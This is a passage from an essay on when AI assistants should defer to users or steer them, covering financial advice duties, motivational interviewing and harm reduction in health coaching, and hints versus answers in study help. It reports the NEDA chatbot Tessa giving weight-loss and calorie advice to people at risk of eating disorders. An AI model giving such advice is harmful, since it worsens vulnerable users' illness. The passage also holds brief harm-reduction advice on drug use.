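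The standards require different things of whoever receives the request:

| Who receives the request | Must ask about | Must disclose or warn about | If the client insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broker who only takes orders | Nothing about whether selling is wise | Fees and terms | Sells |
| US broker who gives a recommendation | Investment profile | Costs, risks and conflicts | May sell against its own recommendation |
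| US fiduciary adviser | Profile, kept up to date | Conflicts, and why it advises holding | Usually sells, or ends the relationship |
| EU adviser | Knowledge, finances and objectives | Written reasons for its advice | Can't recommend an unsuitable sale, but may treat it as the client's own order |
| UK adviser | The client's circumstances | That the sale goes against its advice, and why | May sell once the client acknowledges this |
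| UK firm giving targeted support | Enough to place the client in a group | That its suggestion is for the group | The client may ignore the suggestion |
| General chatbot | No settled duty | No settled duty | Can't sell if its access is read-only |
| Trading agent | No settled duty | The platform's general risk warnings | Sells if it has access to the account |

The Robinhood agent could not sell this fund, because its account can't be a retirement account, but future agents may not have the same limit.

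Advice to be patient can be self-interested too. An adviser who charges a 1% annual fee on a $160,000 fund earns $1,600 a year if the client leaves the money invested and nothing if the client withdraws it. The adviser may be right to recommend holding, but should disclose that fee. A broker who earns a commission on each trade has an incentive to recommend trading.

Silence can also count as advice. SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest* explains that if a broker has agreed to monitor an account, the rule covers its implicit recommendations to hold. By the same reasoning, if the price falls, an assistant that has promised to watch the fund should explain why it thinks the client should hold it rather than stay silent.

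Once it has the answers, the assistant should say what it thinks of the sale and offer alternatives, such as selling only enough to cover a year's expenses or choosing a date to reconsider. If the client still wants to sell everything, an assistant with the power to trade should place the order that day. It should wait only if it suspects fraud or serious impairment, or if the client gave it a binding instruction when calmer.

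### The client's impatience

Present bias could lead this client to sell even if the adviser met every standard. Selling brings relief tonight and most of its cost comes later, so the client, like the buyer of the £900 phone, may want to sell now even though they would have rejected the idea before the crash. An honest adviser with no commission and a complete profile of the client would recommend holding, but the client would still want to sell and could usually do so.

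These duties mainly address advisers who serve themselves or know too little about the client. An investment profile has entries for time horizon and risk tolerance, but none for present bias (β). If the adviser updates the client's risk tolerance during a crash, they may record the client's fear as a settled dislike of risk, and selling will then seem suitable. The adviser should therefore compare the new answers with those the client gave in a calmer month and ask what explains the difference.

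Under British rules, a client who wants to act against a personal recommendation is an "insistent client". The firm should explain why it advised otherwise and get the client's acknowledgement, preferably in their own words. This resembles deference after a warning, but it is better documented.

Rules that let brokers delay a client's order usually address problems other than impatience. FINRA's Rule 2165, for example, lets a broker temporarily hold a transaction in the account of someone who is 65 or older or impaired, if it reasonably suspects financial exploitation. The law deals with impatience mostly through the design of financial products, such as the 10% charge on early withdrawals from retirement accounts. That charge discourages withdrawals whether the client's adviser is good or bad, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling a fund and leaving the money in cash in the account.

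A test of financial assistants should therefore keep the investment profile fixed and change only how the client asks. One client could be calm, another frightened, and a third frightened but insistent after hearing the warning. The recommendation should be the same in all three cases, but an agent with authority to trade should still carry out the third client's order. To test loyalty separately, researchers could tell the model that its provider earns a fee on the sale and see whether its advice changes.

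### Whether automated advice helps

Older robo-advice helped some people considerably. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied an Indian brokerage's tool that suggested portfolios and let clients carry out the trades with a click. Clients who had held only a few stocks diversified more and earned higher, less volatile returns. Those who were already diversified benefited much less and traded more. Both groups became less prone to common errors such as selling winning stocks too early and keeping losing ones. This suggests that a tool can counteract a bias simply by making a better choice easy, though a client in a panic could still ignore the tool.

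Tests of language models give mixed results. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors. The models generally adjusted the risk to the investor, and the portfolios' past performance matched professionally managed benchmarks. But Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased Echoes*, found that models' portfolios were riskier in several ways. For example, they tended to chase trends and concentrate on particular countries and industries. Instructions meant to correct these problems only partly worked.

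Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes. Neither study shows how a model responds to a client who panics. Mráz and Shenk found that a small change inside a model could make its advice far more or less patient, which suggests that developers should not assume a model that builds good portfolios in calm markets will also behave well in a crash.

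### A fiduciary duty for assistants

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies that hold a lot of personal data about their users should become "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such companies also owe duties to their shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting that data. This conflict of interest is a serious problem for an assistant that earns money from ads or commissions, but it is also a reason to impose a fiduciary duty.

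A duty of loyalty would stop an assistant from ranking the £900 phone first because it pays the highest commission, or from using what it knows about a lonely user to keep them talking. It would also stop a company from choosing between two versions of a model by which one sells more. But under the SEC's version of the duty, a company can often keep a conflict of interest if it discloses it and the client consents. A present-biased user who wants an answer tonight will accept almost any terms to get it. The withdrawn 2023 proposal is a better model for assistants because it would have made firms remove or neutralise the worst conflicts even if users agreed to them.

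The best-interest duty is harder to extend to AI assistants. A portfolio adviser can usually take the client's goals as given and compare the financial results of different ways to reach them. If the client asks whether to leave a job they hate and lose $300,000 in retirement savings, the adviser can calculate the loss, but no investment profile shows how many years in a better job would be worth it. People also ask assistants to help them decide what their goals should be, so an assistant can't always take those goals as given.

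A general assistant could owe loyalty in everything it does but owe care only for the task it is given, much as the scope of an adviser's relationship with a client limits the adviser's duty. If a user asked about their retirement fund, the assistant would have to learn their time horizon and mention the tax, but it would not have to ask about their pension before giving them a cake recipe. Companies might then use disclaimers to define the task so narrowly that no duty of care remained. To prevent this, a legislature could decide that an assistant that links to a user's accounts and gives personal recommendations owes a duty of care for those recommendations, whatever the terms of service say.

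That might lead some companies to refuse personal questions about money altogether, leaving people who can't afford an adviser with less help than they have now. The British test for targeted support may be a better starting point for those people, because it would let an assistant give limited advice if it had good reason to think the user would be better off with it than with no advice.

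## Health coaching: motivational interviewing and harm reduction

Most people who drink too much already know that it harms them, so another warning adds little. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for treating addiction, helps people find and voice their own reasons to change. It is relevant to the dispute between deference and paternalism because it serves a person's future welfare by helping them reconsider what they want now, without overriding it. However, its average effects are small, and there is little evidence yet that chatbots using it change people's behaviour.

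### Between directing and following

Miller and Rollnick's *Motivational Interviewing* (2013) places helping conversations on a scale from directing, in which the helper tells people what to do, to following, in which the helper listens and lets them work it out. Motivational interviewing is a guiding style between the two. Like a good tour guide, the helper lets people choose where to go but takes an active part in getting them there.

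Most people who need to change a habit are ambivalent: they want to change and also don't. Miller and Rollnick think that helpers make this worse through the "righting reflex", the urge to correct someone who is going wrong. If a helper argues for drinking less, an ambivalent drinker tends to argue for drinking, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. When Miller and Rollnick run exercises in which people imagine being lectured about a change they are unsure of, perhaps one in 20 finds the lecture helpful.

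Practitioners of motivational interviewing call a person's statements in favour of change "change talk" and statements in favour of carrying on "sustain talk". One sentence can contain both: "I should drink less, but it's the only thing that relaxes me."

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors, describes four overlapping processes of motivational interviewing. The counsellor builds trust, mainly by listening (engaging), agrees with the client on a behaviour to discuss (focusing), and draws out the client's reasons for changing it (evoking). A client who is ready decides what to do (planning).

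The main tools of motivational interviewing are open questions, which invite more than a yes or no, and reflections, which offer the counsellor's best guess at what the client means. SAMHSA recommends two or three reflections for each question, since a string of questions can feel like an interrogation. The counsellor acknowledges sustain talk (the client's reasons not to change) but spends more time on change talk (their reasons to change). A client may therefore hear the same reason for change three times: when they give it, when the counsellor reflects it, and in a closing summary.

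### Three replies to a drinker

Suppose a user writes on a Thursday evening, "Awful day. I know I said I'd cut down on weeknights, but can you order me a bottle of red?"

A directive assistant might answer, "You said no wine on weeknights. Regular drinking raises your risk of cancer and liver disease, so have a bath instead." The user will probably respond by defending the wine. A deferential assistant would say, "Done. It'll be there in half an hour." One using motivational interviewing might say, "You want something to take the edge off today, and cutting down still matters to you. What made you decide to do it?"

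The user might answer that wine ruins their sleep and makes them snap at the children in the morning. The assistant could reflect this back ("You'd like to be more patient with them") and ask what they want to do tonight. They might choose a bath, a single glass or the whole bottle. If they say "just order it" at any point, the assistant should order it.

In the β–δ model, suppose the bottle brings 8 units of pleasure tonight and 10 units of harm tomorrow. With a β of 0.6, the user values it at 8 − 0.6 × 10 = +2 and wants it. A warning changes nothing, because the user has already counted the harm. But if talking about the children means that the user would get 3 units of satisfaction tonight from keeping to the plan, they now prefer to skip the wine. The conversation changes their preference by adding an immediate reward for skipping it, without changing β.

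Directive and deferential assistants both treat the request as what the user has settled on wanting, and differ only over whether to grant it. An assistant that uses motivational interviewing treats the request as one side of an argument the user is still having with themselves. It doesn't need to decide which side is the user's true self because, as SAMHSA puts it, "It is not a change goal until the client says so."

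### How well it works for human counsellors

Cochrane's 2023 review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* combined 93 randomised trials involving 22,776 people. The table gives the average reduction in alcohol or drug use, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
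|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.20 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The reviewers had moderate to no confidence in these figures and judged 69 of the trials to be at high risk of bias. They also found no clear effect on people's readiness to change, even though the method is supposed to work by strengthening motivation. However, few trials measured readiness.

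The results for smoking are no stronger. In a Cochrane review that Unbound Medicine summarises, smokers who got motivational interviewing on top of other support were 1.07 times as likely to quit as those who got only the other support. Smokers who got it instead of other support were 1.24 times as likely to quit as those who got the other support. Both confidence intervals included 1, the value for no effect.

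Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, combined 97 trials and found that these interventions increased physical activity by the equivalent of 1,323 steps a day. They found no evidence of a benefit after more than a year. Most of the comparison groups received little or no help. When comparison groups received equally intensive help of another kind, the researchers found no difference, so the attention people received may have mattered more than the method.

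Overall, motivational interviewing seems better than no help and about as good as other competent help. This is more encouraging for an assistant than for a clinic, because a clinic has to choose between treatments that all take a counsellor's time. When a drinker asks an assistant to order wine, the alternative to motivational interviewing is an assistant that just places the order or adds a sentence about cancer.

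Part of the effect of motivational interviewing seems to come from steering. In a New Zealand trial with people dependent on alcohol, Sellman and colleagues (2001) compared it with sympathetic counselling that did not try to influence the direction of change. Six months later, the people who received motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking, while the undirected counselling did no better than usual treatment.

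The timing of a plan may also matter. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes a trial whose manual told therapists to end the session with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of clients grew more committed as they talked, and almost completely stopped using drugs over the next year. In the other third, commitment fell to zero just as the planning began, and they kept using drugs often, though about half as often as before. Those clients might have struggled anyway, but a chatbot that ends every conversation by asking for a plan could push millions of people to plan before they are ready.

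### Chatbots that use the method

*New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing for health, found 15 studies. Only three were randomised trials, and they compared a motivational chatbot with a neutral or a confrontational one. Most of the rest were early tests of prototypes.

The studies of smoking have mostly measured how people felt. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), Mahmood and colleagues had 106 smokers talk to a chatbot. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The study had no control group, and greater confidence does not show that anyone quit. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (2025), Abroms, Wysota and colleagues gave a chatbot to 23 smokers to test whether it was practical and whether they liked it.

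Studies of diet and exercise have similar limits. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) examined reflection and intentions about food. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a test of a GPT-4-based exercise coach with 16 people. The coach kept a supportive tone in 84% of its utterances and tended to ask open questions rather than give unrequested advice. This shows that the model could follow motivational interviewing, but not that anyone exercised more.

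*Bloom* (2025) measured behaviour in 54 people who used an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language-model coach. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. People with the coach enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly in its benefits, which might affect their behaviour later, but four weeks is too short to tell. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* summarises a pilot trial with 36 patients that found more physical activity among people who used a chatbot, but the trial was very small and the summary doesn't attribute the gain to motivational interviewing.

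Two newer papers, *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), assess how well models conduct the conversation. Skill is worth checking, but tests with simulated clients can't show whether the conversations help real people quit smoking. A more useful trial would randomly assign drinkers to a motivational chatbot or to an equally long chat that gives ordinary health information, then compare how much each group drinks six months later.

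### Making a risky choice safer

Harm reduction means accepting that a person will continue a risky activity, at least for now, and trying to make it less dangerous. Clinics do this by handing out clean needles or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. An assistant can do it with the user who says "just order it" by suggesting that they eat first and leave the car at home.

Suppose an adult writes, "I'm taking MDMA at a festival on Saturday. How do I make it safer?" The assistant should say that no use is entirely safe, then answer. It can suggest getting the pills tested, avoiding alcohol and other drugs, taking breaks from dancing, and drinking water without overdoing it. It should also say that anyone who becomes very hot or confused needs medical help at once.

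An assistant is justified in answering a question about a risky activity when the user seems likely to go ahead anyway, the information mainly reduces danger, and the risk falls mostly on the user. Explaining how to get MDMA pills past security doesn't meet the second condition, because it would help the user take the drug without making it safer. Driving home after six drinks doesn't meet the third, because it endangers other people, so the assistant should help the user find a taxi. If the user is still deciding whether to take MDMA, the assistant should discuss that decision before offering tips.

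One objection is that answering condones drug use. But a doctor who treats a smoker's cough isn't endorsing cigarettes, and an assistant can say plainly that not taking the drug is safer. A more serious objection is that people who feel safer may take more risks. If advice cuts the harm of each occasion by a share s but increases the number of occasions by a share g, total harm changes by a factor of

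(1 − s) × (1 + g).

If safety advice cuts the danger of each use of a drug by a fraction s and increases use by a fraction g, total harm still falls as long as g is less than s/(1 − s). If the advice halves the danger, people would have to use the drug more than twice as often to end up worse off. If it cuts the danger by only a tenth, an increase in use of about 11% cancels the benefit. The objection that safety advice encourages drug use is therefore much stronger against trivial tips than against precautions that prevent many deaths.

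Most of the evidence comes from services that hand out supplies or medicines. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017) found that treatment with substitutes such as methadone was associated with half the risk of hepatitis C infection among people who inject drugs, though the evidence for needle programmes alone was weaker. A review by Tse and colleagues (2022), *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, found no evidence that it does.

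The economist Analisa Packham found in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022) that new needle exchanges in the US reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but increased opioid-related deaths. Black and Forsberg discuss in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (2020) the possibility that when some people take medicine to prevent HIV, others feel protected and use condoms less. They conclude that promoting the medicine may still be right, depending partly on whether people can also get sexual health services and public education.

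None of this research tests a chatbot's answers. People can find drug information elsewhere more easily than they can find needles, so an assistant's refusal probably prevents less drug use than closing a clinic would. It may also send the user to a less careful source. When a festival-goer has already decided to take a drug, the case for answering is much stronger than the case for refusing.

### Eating disorders, dependence and emergencies

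In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered people a chatbot called Tessa. According to Michigan Public (2023), researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. The Washington Times (2023) reported that it told users what calorie deficits to aim for, and according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), it recommended measuring body fat. NEDA at first dismissed a complaint about this, then deleted its denial. According to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its human helpline staff.

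Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of Tessa in a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder and found that it modestly reduced concern about weight and shape. That result was not evidence about the version with the new features. Current models are far more capable than Tessa was, but a developer who changes the model behind a health coach still needs to test the coach again.

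Motivational interviewing can do harm when the user has an eating disorder. Someone with anorexia may say that they want to lose more weight and give heartfelt reasons for it. An assistant that accepted this goal and drew out more reasons would strengthen the illness. Harm reduction has a similar problem, because advice on a "safe" way to eat almost nothing would help the person keep harming themselves. The assistant should refuse to set calorie targets but keep talking with the person. It can ask how the illness has made their life worse, explain that fainting or chest pain needs urgent care, and help them find treatment.

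Persuading someone who is dependent on alcohol to quit can endanger them, because sudden withdrawal can cause seizures and can be fatal. Suppose someone who drinks a bottle of vodka a day talks about their daughter and resolves to stop tonight. The assistant should welcome the decision but tell them not to stop abruptly without medical help, even though this means they keep drinking until they get it.

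Some of the listening skills still help in a crisis. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes training helpline counsellors in motivational interviewing, partly because people in crisis often have conflicting feelings about seeking help or ending their lives. But if a user mentions suicide, the assistant should ask directly whether they are in immediate danger and urge them to contact emergency services or someone nearby. If a user's friend has collapsed after taking opioids, open questions would waste time, so the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance and give naloxone if they have it.

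### Whose goal the conversation serves

A counsellor who dwells on change talk and passes lightly over sustain talk is steering the client, who may not notice. Black and Forsberg argue that encouraging any statement in favour of a choice can influence what people do, even if it doesn't reflect their deeper values, and can crowd out good reasons against the choice. They imagine a cancer specialist who sincerely but wrongly believes a patient should have another round of chemotherapy. The specialist could be kind and still talk the patient into it.

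Miller and Rollnick denied in their 2009 paper that motivational interviewing is a way of tricking people. They argued that it can't create a motivation a person lacks, and that the change must be in the person's own interest. They consider it unethical to use the method to sell products, fill beds in private clinics or recruit people for research. The claim that it can't create a motivation is a weak defence, because nearly everyone has some reason to do nearly anything. A bookmaker could easily draw out a thrill-seeker's reasons to bet. If the method couldn't move people towards choices that are bad for them, there would be less need to forbid salespeople to use it.

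Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, writes that people who argue for a position without feeling pressured tend to move towards it. He wants counsellors to decide consciously whether to steer clients towards a particular choice. He would stay neutral with someone deciding whether to have children, but not with a drunk driver or a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. For cases in between, he likes his colleague Terri Moyers's test, which is whether a waitress whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary would accept the counsellor having no opinion.

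The waitress test works better for public clinics than for private assistants, since taxpayers have little stake in whether someone drinks wine on a Thursday. Miller's method for staying neutral is easier to apply to assistants. The counsellor asks about the advantages and disadvantages of each option and gives both equal attention, taking care not to favour one side without realising it. A developer could check an assistant for this bias by counting how often it reflects each side's reasons.

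Motivational interviewing may also be less effective without the one-sidedness that Black and Forsberg object to. Carey and colleagues (2006) tested it with 509 heavy-drinking students. On its own it reduced their drinking, but when the researchers added an exercise on the pros and cons of drinking, the students did no better than the control group.

An assistant can reduce the conflict by steering only towards a goal that the user has chosen, and by saying so. The wine drinker said they wanted to cut down, and may even have a second-order desire not to want the wine. The assistant could say, "You asked me to help you cut down, so I'm going to ask about that. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." If the user had never mentioned cutting down, the assistant should order the bottle without trying to raise doubts. If the danger is grave, as with the man injecting drugs, the assistant may raise the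 subject unprompted, but it should be open about its concern.

The same rule would stop a company from using motivational interviewing for its own ends. If someone asks to cancel a coaching subscription, an assistant could reply, "What made you sign up in the first place?" That would be a good question in a conversation about drinking, but here it would draw out the customer's own reasons to keep paying, so the assistant should cancel the subscription without asking it.

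## Study help: answers now or learning later

Few trials of health chatbots last long enough to show whether people's habits change. Learning is easier to measure, because researchers can let students practice with an assistant and then test them without it. The results suggest that students who just collect answers learn less, while those who use AI for explanations often learn more. For the tired student on Monday evening, this supports offering hints first and giving the answers if the student still wants them, but not withholding answers from an adult who never asked for that.

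### A plain chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

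The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor version of the same model, with instructions that included teachers' solutions, lists of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
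|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those who had only books and notes, but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The scores for the AI groups are the average of the group with only books and notes plus the estimated effect of each tool.

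The pupils misjudged these effects. In surveys after each exam, those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. Those who had used the tutor thought they had done better, but they hadn't. A developer who relied on these opinions would have missed the harm.

Copying seems to explain most of it. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. They found that its errors lowered practice scores, but found no evidence that its faulty methods carried over to matching exam problems. Pupils who had studied those methods would probably have repeated them on the exam. However, the tutor was given the correct solutions as well as instructions not to reveal them, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from withholding answers.

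The exam also came at the end of the same lesson, so the experiment did not measure what pupils remembered a month later. The comparison group spent the whole practice period working, whereas the tired student might otherwise go to bed, and copying out answers may teach at least as much as sleeping.

### What newer trials find

GPT-4 was much weaker than today's assistants, which rarely get school maths wrong. A better model would raise the practice scores of pupils who copy, but it wouldn't necessarily teach them more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in how much students learned with ChatGPT-3.5 and with ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old.

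Ordinary chatbots can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later its lead was 3.9 points, which chance could more easily explain (p = 0.07).

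Both groups spent about the same time on the task, and most AI users asked for explanations. Only 9% simply had the AI do the work. Their essays were far better than the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. These were only a handful of students, and they had chosen to use AI this way. The tired student, though, wants the answers in order to save time. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues. Among pupils who used AI, the loss in exam scores was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest, while those who took as long as pupils without AI scored just as well.

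Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other trials and found that AI raised scores on unaided tests by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. The plain chatbot in Turkey had the worst result of any tool in those trials.

Speed and learning can conflict for adults too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant, also running GPT-4o, that could write all the code. They scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The researchers watched recordings of the assisted group and sorted people by how they had used it:

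| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

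The groups are tiny, and the people who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. But the two people with the best scores got the code first and then asked the assistant questions about it. So an assistant may be able to give a student the answer and still teach them something, if the student then asks why it is right.

The clearest success for an AI tutor comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini assistant, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used it in about half their maths lessons. Scores in those classrooms rose 0.26 standard deviations more than in classrooms with standard lessons, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and an outside organisation ran the tests.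 The teachers planned each lesson, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the result doesn't show what a pupil would gain from using the mode alone.

### Study modes and who can switch them off

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced study modes in 2025. ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode respond to a homework problem with questions, hints and explanations in small steps, and withhold the finished answer at least at first. Students chose these modes themselves. When ChatGPT's study mode launched, students could turn it off mid-conversation, and parents and schools could not lock it on, though OpenAI said it might add that option.

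In the Sierra Leone trial, 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and only 2% gave a direct solution. Pupils mainly wanted direct answers in 5% of conversations, but their teachers had scheduled the sessions and were in the room. Google notes that when a new educational tool is optional, often only about 5% of people use it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites survey evidence that 54% of science and engineering students use AI to support their own reasoning, while 46% use it as a shortcut to answers.

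Students may get used to hints if they can't avoid them. By the fourth session of the study in Turkey, students with the tutor most often began by trying their own answer, while those with the plain chatbot still most often asked for the answer.

### Learning a skill or getting a result

A student's enrolment in a course gives the assistant a good reason to ask, once, whether the student wants to work a problem out or just needs the answer. Enrolment can suggest a standing commitment to learn, but people also enrol because they need the qualification or because their degree requires the course. A literature student in compulsory statistics, for example, may want only to pass. Enrolling also doesn't explicitly tell the assistant to refuse later requests, so it can't bind the student as a clear instruction on Sunday could.

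When a shop owner needs one script to merge two spreadsheets, however, the assistant should write it, because learning to program might take weeks and the owner may never need the skill again.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, offer a way to tell when giving up a skill matters. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own actions within a particular area of skill, which requires competence in that area and values that are really the person's own. They accept that a programmer who gets worse at writing code unaided may lose nothing important if they write better code with the assistant than they did before. They worry more about people losing judgment, citing evidence that doctors who relied on AI systems became less confident in their own diagnoses, which could make them slower to reject a wrong suggestion.

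Buijsman and colleagues treat acquiring a skill differently from letting it fade. Most adults can safely leave arithmetic to a calculator, but children still learn it because it gives them a feel for numbers. Similarly, someone who learns to program understands what a program should do and where it might go wrong. They therefore suggest sometimes suspending the AI during training, and having people in high-stakes jobs regularly work without it, as pilots do.

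Part of this argument depends on AI being less reliable than a calculator, with failures that are harder to spot. That gap has narrowed a lot for school maths and routine code, so programmers now have less reason to practise catching small slips. They still need to judge whether the code does what the client wanted.

Present bias can also make people give up a skill they would rather keep. Suppose handing a task to the assistant saves a junior programmer 2 units of effort today but loses them 3 units of skill later. With a β of 0.6, they value handing it over at 2 − 0.6 × 3 = +0.2 and do so every time, although each task leaves them 1 unit worse off. If the assistant asks how they want to handle next month's tasks, they value handing them over at 0.6 × (2 − 3) = −0.6 and will ask for help writing the code themselves instead. The shop owner loses no useful skill, so they would choose the same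 in advance as on the day. Most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than learning through reading and trial and error, so some of them might welcome being asked in advance.

### Three designs for Monday evening

An assistant could give a tired student answers on request, start with hints but let the student skip them, or refuse because the student or the school told it to.

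| Design | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on request | The plain chatbot in Turkey; ChatGPT in Contractor and Reyes's experiment | Whether a tired student would otherwise study at all |
| Hints first, with an override | Trials of written advice on how to use AI | How often tired students would use the override |
| Refusal set by the student or school | The tutor in Turkey | Whether it works without supervision |

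Pupils in Turkey could not override the tutor's hints. It was instructed never to give the full solution, and staff stopped pupils from opening other websites. Its success therefore isn't direct evidence for hints with an override. Written advice is closer to a mode that students can leave, and its results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe one experiment in which advice raised later scores by 0.22 standard deviations, and another in which it led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

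Good hints can lead a student to study even when the assistant would give the answers on request. With the usual numbers, the student values Monday's session at −1.6. If hints cut the effort from 10 units to 8 without reducing what the student learns, the value rises to −8 + 0.6 × 14 = +0.4, and the student will choose to study. If the hints give away so much that the benefit falls from 14 to 12, the value is −8 + 0.6 × 12 = −0.8, and the student will ask for the answers.

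An assistant's refusal to give answers is hard to enforce. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. A student who chose the refusal in advance may be more willing to respect it.

Giving hints first is the best of these designs for a student who planned on Sunday to study but didn't ask the assistant to refuse to give answers. The assistant can mention the plan, give a hint for the first problem, and say that it will write the answers if the student prefers. If the student asks again, it should write them, and it could then offer one similar problem to try without help. Students are poor judges of how much they have learned, and they would find out more from a single attempt than from the assistant's opinion. If the student had told the assistant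 on Sunday not to give in even if they insisted, it should refuse to write the answers that evening.

### What schools and parents may decide

A teacher doesn't need pupils' consent to ban calculators from an exam. A school that can require pupils to practise can also limit an assistant to hints while they practise, and parents can do the same for homework. In Sierra Leone, Google's researchers got consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the pupils.

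The case for a lock is strongest for young children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* warns that primary pupils may be especially likely to accept a chatbot's output uncritically, because their awareness of their own thinking is still developing. A nine-year-old can't easily tell when they have had enough hints, so a teacher or parent should control the override. A 16-year-old will soon have to manage without a lock, and a school could prepare them by allowing a few overrides a week. In either case, the school's authority covers only schoolwork, not what a pupil asks at home out of curiosity.

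A university has less authority because its students are adults. It may ban AI answers in marked work, since other people use marks to judge what a student can do and cheating is unfair to classmates. If a student says that a problem set counts towards their mark and the university has banned AI answers, the assistant should explain the material but not write the answers. For unmarked practice, the university can advise students to use a study mode, but students can decide for themselves.

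An assistant locked into giving hints instead of answers also needs another way to help pupils who are stuck. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger maths gained more from Guided Learning, and a weaker pupil may not know enough to use a hint. When several hints have failed, the assistant should work through a similar problem in full and then let the pupil try the original again.

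## What people accept from an assistant that steers them

A school can lock an assistant into giving hints, but an adult who dislikes being steered can switch the feature off or open a different assistant. Surveys suggest that most people accept being steered towards goals they share, provided they can see the steering and the assistant doesn't spend their money or act without asking. But when people use assistants, they tend to rate more candid ones lower. Neither finding settles whether an assistant may steer a particular user.

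### Which nudges win majorities

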